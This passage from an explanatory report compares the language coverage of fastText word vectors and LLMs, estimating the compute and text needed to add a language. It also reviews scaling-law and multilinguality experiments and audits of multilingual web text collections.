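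### Vectors also need text

fastText's developers found a similar weakness in their own analogy test, where Hindi scored 32% and the other nine languages scored between 65% and 78%. Missing words don't explain the difference, because the Polish vocabulary covered even fewer of the questions than the Hindi one (63% against 71%), and Polish still scored 68%.

Grave and colleagues concluded that vectors for low-resource languages such as Hindi were much worse than those for other languages. Their evidence suggests that scarce text was the cause, since Hindi had the least web text of the ten languages, at 1.9 billion words. But Finnish had only about three times as much and scored 70%. The questions also differed between languages, and the Hindi set left out several grammatical categories because the answers would have been phrases. The quality of the text and the choice of questions may therefore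 account for some of the gap.

Twi, spoken in Ghana, and Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, are clearer cases. According to *Nsanku* (2026), Alabi and colleagues found that the Twi vectors fastText learned from Wikipedia had a vocabulary of only 935 words. Most of the words in the Yoruba vectors came from other languages, including English, French and Arabic. *Natural language processing for African languages* reports that in both languages, the vectors' similarity scores had a correlation of just 0.14 with human ratings. Adding web text lowered the Yoruba correlation to 0.07. Training on small, carefully chosen collections of text raised the correlations to 0.35 for Twi and 0.32 for Yoruba.

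Some of the 294 languages on fastText's list had vectors that were close to useless, and training on well-chosen text could improve them considerably. Word vectors need less text than language models, but they still need enough text in the right language.

### What word vectors can and cannot do

Researchers still use word vectors when they need something that is small, easy to inspect and takes little computation. Looking up a word's vector in a table doesn't require running a neural network. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Dufter, Kassner and Schütze in which fastText beat BERT, an early neural encoder, on a modified test of factual knowledge in ten languages while producing 0.3% of BERT's carbon emissions.

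Word vectors are also used to build dictionaries. In *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages* (2024), Rathnayake, Thilakarathna and colleagues aligned vectors without a starter dictionary and published English–Sinhala and English–Punjabi word lists. Linguists use vectors to study how words express grammar. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026), a simple classifier identified a Polish word's part of speech from its fastText vector with 95% accuracy, compared with 22% for always guessing the most common one.

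Researchers are also still developing word vectors. *Beyond Subtokens* (2026) describes word vectors built from characters. In tests on Faroese, versions trained only on Icelandic, a closely related language, did better than fastText trained on Faroese.

Word vectors can't hold a conversation, follow an instruction or translate a sentence. A programmer could use Faroese vectors to improve a search engine, but a patient couldn't ask them to explain a hospital letter. An LLM can try to do this in any language it has learned something of, though its explanation may be good, poor or dangerously wrong.

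For translating sentences, the main alternative to an LLM is a dedicated translation system. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compared several of each and found that Google's translation system scored highest in most languages. GPT-5.4 was best at translating into Burmese and Kinyarwanda, but overall the LLMs were not competitive with dedicated systems in low-resource languages.

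The number of languages covered doesn't measure the same thing for all these products. Adding a language to fastText gives programmers another table of word vectors to build on, while adding one to Gemini or Claude lets people ask for almost anything in that language, with no guarantee of a good answer.

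## What one more language costs in computing and text

Li and colleagues blamed cost for the short language lists of LLMs. That cost is fairly easy to estimate, and Hindi is a convenient test case because Grave and colleagues published exact counts of the Hindi text they had in 2017. Some of the estimates below could be off by a factor of two or three, but the gap is large enough that this matters little.

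### Estimated cost of Hindi word vectors

The Hindi Wikipedia had 39.7 million words. Suppose a skip-gram program learns a vector of 300 numbers for each word and looks at about six neighbours at a time. Suppose it also uses fastText's defaults of five random words per neighbour and five passes through the text.

1. To score a pair of words, the program multiplies 300 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, which takes about 600 operations.
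2. Adjusting the two vectors takes about 600 operations each, so a pair costs 1,800 in all.
3. Each neighbour involves six pairs, one with the neighbour itself and five with random words. Six neighbours make 36 pairs, or about 65,000 operations per word of text.
4. Five passes through 39.7 million words bring the total to about 13 trillion operations, or 1.3 × 10^13.

This estimate ignores word fragments, which add to the work, but the job is still small. A few processor cores that together perform ten billion operations a second would finish in about 20 minutes. That is consistent with the 47 minutes Guzmán-Landa and colleagues needed to train Nahuatl vectors on a somewhat larger text.

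### Estimated cost of a Hindi language model

For LLMs there is a standard formula, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to learn from the error. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for programming, explains that this takes twice as many operations because the computer has to work out the effect of changing each parameter and of changing each number that the parameter was multiplied by. Training therefore takes six operations per parameter for each token, two forwards and four backwards.

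The formula leaves out the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another. According to Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, this step would add about 8% to the computation for a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, that reads 4,096 tokens at a time.

How many tokens should such a model see? The usual answer comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

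L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E is the part that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. A fixed computing budget fixes the product of model size (N) and amount of text (D), so a bigger model has to be trained on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates the best balance between the two. If α and β are both about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters is 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20, whatever the budget.

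Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on much less text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 140 billion tokens and about 5.9 × 10^21 operations, some 450 million times as many operations as training the Wikipedia vectors.

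However, this comparison overstates the computing an LLM needs per language, because one model can cover many languages. If the total is divided equally among 100 languages, Hindi accounts for a hundredth of it. This division is reasonable, since Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATLAS* that covering twice as many languages without losing quality takes nearly twice the computing. The Wikipedia vectors in the comparison were also poor. Adding the web text that Grave and colleagues used in 2018 would multiply the computing needed to train them by about 48 at the same settings.

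| Estimated training run | Text | Operations | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi vectors, Wikipedia only | 40 million words | 1.3 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Hindi vectors, Wikipedia and web | 1.9 billion words | 6.2 × 10^14 | 48 |
| Hindi's share of a 100-language LLM | 1.4 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10^19 | 4.5 million |
| LLM for Hindi alone | 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10^21 | 450 million |

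Even on the fairest comparison, between the second and third rows, the LLM costs nearly 100,000 times more.

A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the Hindi-only run in about 170 days. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost about $12,000, which many universities could afford. Finding 140 billion tokens of Hindi is a bigger problem.

### How much text a model needs

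The 140 billion tokens the model would need are about 3,500 times the number of words in the 2017 Hindi Wikipedia and 74 times the number in the Hindi text that Grave and colleagues extracted from their web crawl. They counted whole words, whereas an LLM's tokens are often parts of words. If a tokenizer cut every Hindi word in two, the model would need 70 billion words, about 1,800 times as many as the Hindi Wikipedia had.

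Sharing one model among many languages makes the text requirement much easier to meet. The 2017 crawl had enough Hindi text to fill an equal share of 1.4 billion tokens. But most languages had far less text than Hindi. For a language with 10 million words, more than most of fastText's 294 languages had on Wikipedia, filling that share would mean using the same text about 140 times.

Following the 20-to-1 rule gives the best model for a given amount of computing. A developer who is short of text can still train a 7-billion-parameter model on much less, but the model will be worse than expected for its size and cost.

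In practice, developers now go far beyond the rule in the other direction. Among the models in Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table compiled by a research group, Llama 3-70B had 214 tokens per parameter and EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, had about 438. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts recent models at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio as of August 2025, and reports that the ratio had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. (For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, it counts those in use.)

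Small models are trained on even more text per parameter. According to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Google trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on roughly 4 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 per parameter. The figures in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) work out to about 1,500 per parameter for Index-1.9B, which the Chinese company Bilibili trained on 2.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model is cheaper to run, so the extra training pays for itself if enough people use the model.

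At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the Hindi model would need 7 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times the 2017 crawl. On the same assumptions, the computing bill would rise fifty-fold, to around $600,000. A large company could easily pay that, but too little Hindi text has been written to supply that many tokens.

### Repeating scarce text

The obvious remedy for too little text is to train on it several times, as fastText does by default. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to test how well this works for LLMs (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes through the same 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on one pass through 178 billion unique tokens.

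After that the returns diminish. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the earlier formula with an "effective" amount of text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, which they estimated at about 15, sets how fast repeats lose their value. The formula gives these results:

| Passes through the text | Value of all passes, in multiples of the unique text | Value of the last pass |
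|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

Each pass over the same text teaches the model less because it can already predict more of the text. However many times a text is repeated, it is worth at most 16 times its length in new text. For Hindi, Wikipedia and the 2017 crawl together could stand in for at most 31 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the 140 billion the model needs. Muennighoff and colleagues gave 100 million tokens as a realistic figure for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one large web collection. With repetition, that is worth at most 1.6 billion tokens, or about 1% of what the model needs.

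Newer experiments suggest that even the 2023 formula is too optimistic about repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But at up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeats were worth, on average, only half as much as new text by the fourth or fifth pass. At 300 tokens per parameter, it took about ten passes to fall to half. The 2023 formula puts that point at about the 25th pass.

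Repetition can also do harm, which the older formula can't represent. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. These models had begun to overfit, learning the particular text at the expense of the language. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also predicts that more repetition does harm beyond a certain computing budget.

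A fixed supply of text therefore limits the useful size of a model as well as the number of passes. For 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula predicts the lowest loss from a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 passes. That model is less than a twentieth the size of the Hindi model in the example. Chai and Xiong used English text, mostly small models and one set of training settings, so the exact figure may not carry over. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results on 100 million tokens with 20 to 60 times more parameters and passes than the single-pass optimum, which took about 7,000 times the computation. The two studies differ on when to stop, but in both, extra computation eventually stops making up for missing text.

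When Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language at a time, the returns on extra computing also fell off in Hindi and Swahili after many passes through the text. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study that gave existing models further training, capped repetition at six passes. Swedish and Persian had enough text that one pass sufficed and Estonian needed 4.5, but most of the other languages reached the cap.

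When a language has too little training text, text in a bigger language can partly make up for it. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) found that when Arabic text was scarce, adding English text improved a model more than searching for better training settings did.

### The cost of using a model

After training, an LLM needs more computation every time it is used. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to produce a token, because it only has to run forwards. With 7 billion parameters, that is about 14 billion operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Using 49 billion parameters takes about 98 billion operations per token.

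Looking up a word vector takes almost no arithmetic, but a neural model, as Gurgurov and colleagues point out, has to process each new text from scratch. By the estimates above, the 7-billion-parameter model uses as many operations to write 900 tokens as the skip-gram program needed to learn all the Hindi Wikipedia vectors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses that many to write about 130 tokens, a fairly short paragraph.

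Memory also matters, especially on a cheap phone. The Hindi Wikipedia of 2017 had about 183,000 words that occurred at least five times. A table of their vectors takes up 220 megabytes at four bytes per number, not counting word fragments. The LLM's parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, though developers can compress them.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

C = 6ND estimates the computation in one pretraining run. It leaves out failed runs, the work of collecting and cleaning text, and nearly everything that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

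A developer who wants the model to follow instructions in Hausa needs examples of good answers in Hausa, written by people or translated and then checked. Human raters who compare the model's answers have to know Hausa well enough to notice when an answer is fluent but wrong. The developer also has to repeat safety tests in Hausa, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa.

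The computing and text needed to add a language hardly depend on how many people speak it. Writing ten thousand instruction examples takes as much work for a language with 50,000 speakers as for one with 50 million, and the smaller language probably has fewer professional translators to do it. Adding more chips does little to reduce this work. Word vectors avoid most of these requirements because they need only running text.

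### Whether a model runs out of room

Languages in a shared model also have to fit into a fixed number of parameters, but a theorem from 2026 shows that, in one respect at least, they need very little room. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how many numbers a vector needs if it is to represent words or texts well in many languages at once. They set two main conditions:

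- **Structure within each language:** the similarities between meanings must have the same order in every language. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same must hold for the German words.
- **Alignment between languages:** a word must be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, in any language.

They also required every word to have a different vector. Otherwise a model could satisfy both conditions by giving "dog" and its German translation "Hund" the same one.

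The proof starts with one set of vectors for meanings and adds a short tag to each, the same for every word in a language. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the English and German tags have a similarity of 0.95. If the tag and the meaning carry equal weight, the similarity of two words is the average of the two parts:

- "dog" and "cat": (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9
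- "dog" and "Hund": (1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975
- "dog" and "Katze" (cat): (0.8 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875

"Hund" is closest to "dog", as it should be. The German words "Hund" and "Katze" have identical tags, so they score 0.9, the same as the English pair.

Only the tags take up extra room. The length they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, because the number of sufficiently distinct tags grows exponentially with tag length. Bafna and colleagues prove that 30 extra numbers per vector, a tenth of the length of the Hindi vectors in the example, are enough for 7,000 languages, which is roughly all there are.

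The theorem assumes that all languages share the same concepts, related in the same way. The researchers accept that real languages differ, and that concepts specific to one language would take up more room. The theorem also covers only how the vectors are arranged. It doesn't count the parameters a model needs to map a Hindi sentence to the right vector, or those a chatbot needs to produce grammatical Hindi. Proving that a good arrangement exists doesn't show that training will find it, or how much text that would take.

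Bafna and colleagues also trained small encoders on up to 100 languages, in eight set-ups. In four set-ups, quality fell as they added languages. In the other four, quality held steady or improved on at least one measure, and the languages being tested generally still had a large amount of training text.

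## Training experiments that add languages to a model

Researchers test whether adding languages makes a model worse at the others by training the same kind of model several times, with more languages each time. Experiments since 2019 have produced conflicting results, largely because they held different things constant. Some fixed the total amount of text, so each added language left less text for the rest. Others fixed the amount of text in each language.

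### The curse of multilinguality

The term "curse of multilinguality" comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). They trained encoders of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every run included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in both high-resource and low-resource languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

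Conneau and colleagues explained this as a trade-off. A small language benefits from training alongside similar, larger ones, but each added language leaves fewer parameters for every language if the total is fixed. When they widened the network, a 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one. A 100-language model stayed behind even with a still wider network, which they attributed to the token list staying the same size. In a separate test, enlarging the token list from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised accuracy by 2.8 points with the total number of parameters unchanged.

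Conneau and colleagues also had to decide how often to train the model on each language. If a program picks training examples in proportion to the available text, languages with little text hardly appear. The researchers therefore raised each language's amount of text to the power 0.3 before calculating its share of the examples. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another then supplies only about 8 times as many examples. Higher powers favoured English and French, and lower ones favoured Swahili and Urdu.

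The final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters, covered 100 languages, and was competitive with English-only models on English tests. A large enough model could apparently avoid most of the loss in performance from adding languages.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models to test how adding other languages affects a model's performance in each of 252 languages. They started with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of a language, where that much text existed, and added text from ten others. They then estimated how much text in the first language alone would have produced an equally good model.

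Adding 1 billion tokens from similar languages improved performance in languages with 1 million tokens about as much as having 22% more text would, but hurt performance in languages with 1 billion tokens as much as losing 63% of their text. The largest gain for low-resource languages was equivalent to having 33% more text, and the worst declines for high-resource languages were equivalent to losing more than 85% of it.

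The gain for small languages is modest, since a billion tokens of related languages helped about as much as 220,000 tokens in the language itself. Chang and colleagues concluded that training on very many languages at once might not be best for any of them. But their largest model had 45 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the 7 billion in the Hindi example, and they suspected that the models' limited capacity caused the losses.

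### The ATLAS formula

Longpre and colleagues worked with much larger models. *ATLAS* reports 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the curse, they trained models on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and gave each language in a mixture an equal share of the text. They then added K, the number of languages, to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

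As before, N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that no model can remove. D is now the number of tokens in only the language under test. With one language, K is 1 and the formula is the same as the old one.

The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore increases the loss from limited model size by about 8% (the curse of multilinguality) and reduces the loss from limited text by about 3% (cross-lingual transfer). Both effects are small for a single doubling, but they compound over many.

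A developer can cancel the extra loss with a larger model and more text. Longpre and colleagues worked out the cheapest combination for a model that is to serve r times as many languages equally well:

- parameters grow by r^(φ/α)
- total text grows by r^(1 + ψ/β)
- computing grows by the product of the two, which comes to r^0.97

To serve four times as many languages, a model needs to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text. Each language needs 32% less text because what the model learns from one language helps it with others.

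LLaMA covers 20 languages and fastText covers 294, which is 14.7 times as many. By the same formula, expanding LLaMA to 294 languages would take about 13.6 times as much computing.

| | Four times as many languages | From 20 languages to 294 (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 times | About 1.9 times |
| Total text | 2.74 times | About 7 times |
| Text per language | 32% less | About 52% less |
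| Computing | 3.8 times | About 13.6 times |

The right-hand column goes far beyond the evidence, since no mixture in the experiment had more than 50 languages. Its figures also depend on enough text existing in each language. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters is trained on 140 billion tokens, divided equally among 20 languages. To perform equally well in 294 languages, a model would need about 13 billion parameters and nearly a trillion tokens, or 3.4 billion per language. The web collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, which is more than enough, but only 770 million of Swahili. The model would have to train on the Swahili text more than four times. For a language with 10 million tokens, it would need over 300 passes, far beyond the point where repetition stops helping.

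The calculation suggests that limited model capacity explains little of the gap in language coverage between word vectors and LLMs, because a model has to grow less than twofold to hold almost 15 times as many languages. The computing required doesn't grow unusually fast either. Covering 14.7 times as many languages takes 13.6 times the computing for an LLM, slightly less than the 14.7 times for word vectors if each set is trained on the same amount of text. The difference is that each language in an LLM takes vastly more computing to begin with and needs text that most languages don't have.

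### Four hundred languages in one model

In another set of experiments, the curse of multilinguality almost disappeared. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40 billion tokens, and the other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text in a large web collection.

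They divided the 60 billion tokens in two ways. Under natural proportions, each language's share of the tokens matched its share of the collection. Under temperature sampling, they evened out the shares by raising them to a power of about 0.3, almost the same as the one used for XLM-R.

| Languages besides English | English loss, natural proportions | English loss, evened out | Tokens for the 25 largest, natural proportions | Tokens for the 25 largest, evened out |
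|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60.1 billion | 60.1 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 55.8 billion | 40.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55.1 billion | 30.5 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55.0 billion | 25.3 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55.0 billion | 22.1 billion |

When the training data kept languages in their natural proportions, English loss was the same with 400 languages as with 25. When the model saw more of the small languages, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, or about 1%. Scores on English benchmarks fell by about one point or less as the number of languages grew, which is within the margin of error.

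Token counts explain most of the difference. With 400 languages in natural proportions, the 300 smallest shared about 0.1 billion of the 60 billion tokens, an average of roughly 330,000 each, so adding them took almost no text from the larger languages. With more even shares, the same 300 languages got about 16.6 billion tokens, an average of 55 million each, and the 25 largest lost 63% of their text. Under those shares, loss in languages other than English rose by up to about 0.1.

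Foroutan and colleagues repeated the experiments to separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of having less text in each. Each time they doubled the number of languages, they kept the amount of text in the earlier ones the same as in the previous run. Loss stayed stable when the languages kept their natural proportions of the text, and rose less than before when the proportions were evened out. Part of the apparent curse of multilinguality therefore came from having less text in each language.

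They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of English in models with 1.1 billion parameters and 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages stayed fairly steady until English made up about 40% of the text, and then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the total without harming the others.

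These results are compatible with ATLAS because the two studies had different aims. Longpre and colleagues gave all languages equal shares and calculated what it would take to serve every one of them equally well. Foroutan and colleagues fixed the amount of English and tested whether adding languages made the model worse at English and the other large languages. Going from 4 languages to 50 changes most of the training text if all languages have equal shares, while going from 100 to 400 in natural proportions changes about a tenth of one per cent of it.

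Foroutan and colleagues also reported losses only as averages over groups of up to 200 languages, so we can't tell from their results how well the model learned the 200 smallest. A developer can evidently add hundreds of languages to the training text with almost no loss of performance in the large ones, as long as the small ones get hardly any training. Trained coverage is therefore easy to expand, but it is very weak evidence of working coverage.

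Foroutan and colleagues blame the remaining losses on limited model size and on the poor quality of text in small languages. The second explanation is plausible, but they didn't clean that text and repeat the runs, so they can't separate the effect of its quality from the effect of giving it a larger share of the training data.

Researchers also tested whether a model learns better when languages are added to its training in stages, for example English first, then Arabic, Chinese and Russian, then everything else. Each new stage temporarily made the model worse at the languages from earlier stages. By the end of training, loss in the languages other than English was about the same whatever the order. The model did better in English when English came first, but only because it was then trained on more English text overall.

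### Smaller experiments from 2026

Two newer studies show that the curse still appears in small models. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) is the better controlled study. A pixel language model reads text as an image, so it has no tokenizer. This rules out the explanation, suspected by some researchers, that multilingual models do worse simply because their tokenizers split words badly in each language.

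Kesen and colleagues trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages. The first four were English, Hindi, Traditional Chinese and Ukrainian. Each language received the same amount of text and computing in every run, so adding languages reduced only the model's capacity available to each one. Results in the first four languages were still worse with 16 languages than with 4 on all five benchmarks.

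A model with 307 million parameters, trained on the same 16 languages, beat the four-language model on all five. On a set of English tests, the smaller 16-language model scored 73.3 and the larger one 79.6. This is good evidence that limited capacity can cause the curse even without tokenizer problems or a shortage of text. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and none of the models can generate text, which limits the evidence.

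Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a far smaller model, with 1.49 million parameters, to turn spellings such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". The training data ranged from 1 to 12 sets of social media text, each in a different language or mix of languages. The score is 1 if the model corrects everything, 0 if it does no better than leaving the text alone, and negative if it makes the text worse.

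Averaged over ten of the twelve sets, the score was 0.312 for models trained on one language, 0.316 for two and 0.191 for twelve, a fall of about 40% from the peak. The fall was about 52% when Rahbar held the total amount of training text fixed. The English score fell from 0.384 when English was trained alone to 0.088 in the full mixture, and the Dutch score fell from 0.464 to 0.164.

Spanish and Italian, the two sets left out of the average, had the fewest misspelled words to learn from. The model did more harm than good in both, but the harm shrank as other languages were added. Its score rose from −0.847 to −0.451 in Spanish and from −0.614 to −0.304 in Italian. As in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the languages with the least to learn from improved when trained with others, and most of the rest got worse. The size of that decline is weak evidence about LLMs, however, because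 the 3-billion-parameter models of Foroutan and colleagues are about 2,000 times as large as this one.

### Which languages help each other

The effect of an added language also depends on which language it is. In its general form, the ATLAS formula counts text in other languages towards the language under test, but at a discount. Longpre and colleagues first tried one discount for all the other languages, then gave separate discounts to the three that most often appeared alongside the language under test. This change raised the share of variation in loss that the formula explained from 66% to 82% on mixtures left out of the fitting.

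They also measured transfer between pairs of languages, using models with 2 billion parameters:

1. They trained one model on a single language, such as Portuguese, and noted its loss after 42 billion tokens.
2. They trained another model on equal amounts of Portuguese and a second language, such as Spanish.
3. They counted how many tokens the two-language model needed to reach the same loss in Portuguese.

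If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion in each language, Spanish has neither helped nor hindered, and the pair scores 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. Sharing a language family raised the transfer scores, and sharing a script raised them more. But even pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so a typical partner language slowed learning. Larger models showed more transfer and less interference.

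English was the most widely useful partner, ranking among the five best for 19 of 30 languages. French did so for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (a correlation of −0.11). Pairs that shared both a language family and a script, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, were much more likely to help each other equally.

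The scores for low-resource languages are less certain. Longpre and colleagues measured pairs directly in only ten languages, among which Hindi and Vietnamese had some of the least text. They estimated the rest by training a multilingual model further on one language and recording how the model's loss changed in the others. The estimates matched the direct measurements well, but nobody checked them on pairs of small languages. The finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language in the study comes from such estimates.

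Foroutan and colleagues compared English with a closer language, Russian, as the main helper for Slavic languages and others written in the Cyrillic alphabet. They also trained models with both helpers. English and Russian worked about equally well until the helper made up more than half of the text. From 60% upwards, when little text was left for the other languages, Russian was slightly better. A mixture of English and Russian gave the lowest loss. English text is plentiful and covers many subjects, which may make up for the language's distance from others such as Kazakh or Bulgarian.

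The studies disagree about which kind of similarity between languages matters. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the languages share tokens. Chang and colleagues found that similar grammar mattered most and that shared vocabulary added little. Kesen and colleagues found that adding four languages in the Latin alphabet hurt performance on the original languages about as much as adding four in new scripts. The new languages improved, as did others in the same scripts. Rahbar found no reliable link between a language's distance from the others and the best number of partner languages. A developer can't yet choose partner languages by family and expect a predictable gain.

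### Training from scratch or adapting a model

A developer who cares about only one language can avoid competition between languages by training a model on that language alone. Alternatively, the developer can continue training an existing multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model had already been trained on 1 trillion tokens in about 420 languages.

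The adapted model was better at first because it began with some knowledge of the language and of many others. The model trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and did so soonest in English. The point at which it caught up would probably change with a different starting model, and larger models needed more computing to reach that point.

Few languages have that much text. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, English has 2.8 trillion tokens, Russian 705 billion and French 363 billion, so all three pass the upper figure. Chinese, with 125 billion, falls short of even the lower one. Hindi would need about 18 passes through its text to reach 144 billion tokens, and Swahili about 187. Their comparison ignores the declining value of repeated text, so it understates how far short such languages fall. For almost any low-resource language,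 it is better to start from a model that has already learned other languages.

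## Audits of the text available for training

The result of training a new model or adapting an old one depends on how much text is available in the language. Most of that text comes from the web, and most large open collections start from Common Crawl. Auditors check how much text each language has and how much of the text labeled as a given language is actually in that language.

### How much text each language has

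English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Languages of poorer countries have too few web addresses for their number of speakers, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank article behind this comparison, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) add that English has a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to train leading models.

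Word counts are more useful than counts of web addresses, because a page can hold ten words or ten thousand. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) lists word counts for the 80 largest languages in its collection, which leaves out English because an earlier collection, FineWeb, covers it.

| Language | Native speakers | Words in FineWeb or FineWeb2 | Words per native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
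| English | 390 million | About 13 trillion | 33,000 |
| Icelandic | 350,000 | 1.7 billion | 4,800 |
| Hindi | 345 million | 11.2 billion | 32 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 million | 934 million | 14 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 240 million | 7 |
| Kashmiri | 7 million | Not among the 80 largest | Unknown |

The speaker numbers are approximate, and the one for Amharic is well above the 22 million that Joshi and colleagues used. The English word count is estimated from the 17 trillion tokens that *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports for FineWeb, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. Icelandic has seven times as much text as Amharic but a hundredth as many speakers. Hindi has about six times as many words as Grave and colleagues extracted from their 2017 crawl, but still far fewer than a model trained only on Hindi would need.

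Token counts overstate the amount of text in some languages. In FineWeb2, Spanish has about 1.3 tokens per word, Basque about 2.1 and Finnish about 2.4.

The amount of text found also depends on how thoroughly people search for it. Oepen and colleagues added old crawls from the Internet Archive to those from Common Crawl and collected 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2 and 2.7 trillion in MADLAD-400, a Google collection from 2023. Their collection has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, about twice as many as either of the others.

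Text collections now include many languages but have little text for most of them. *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers 2,282 languages but classifies only 155 as high- or medium-resource. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, of which only 203 have at least 10,000 documents and 642 have 100 or fewer.

### What Common Crawl misses

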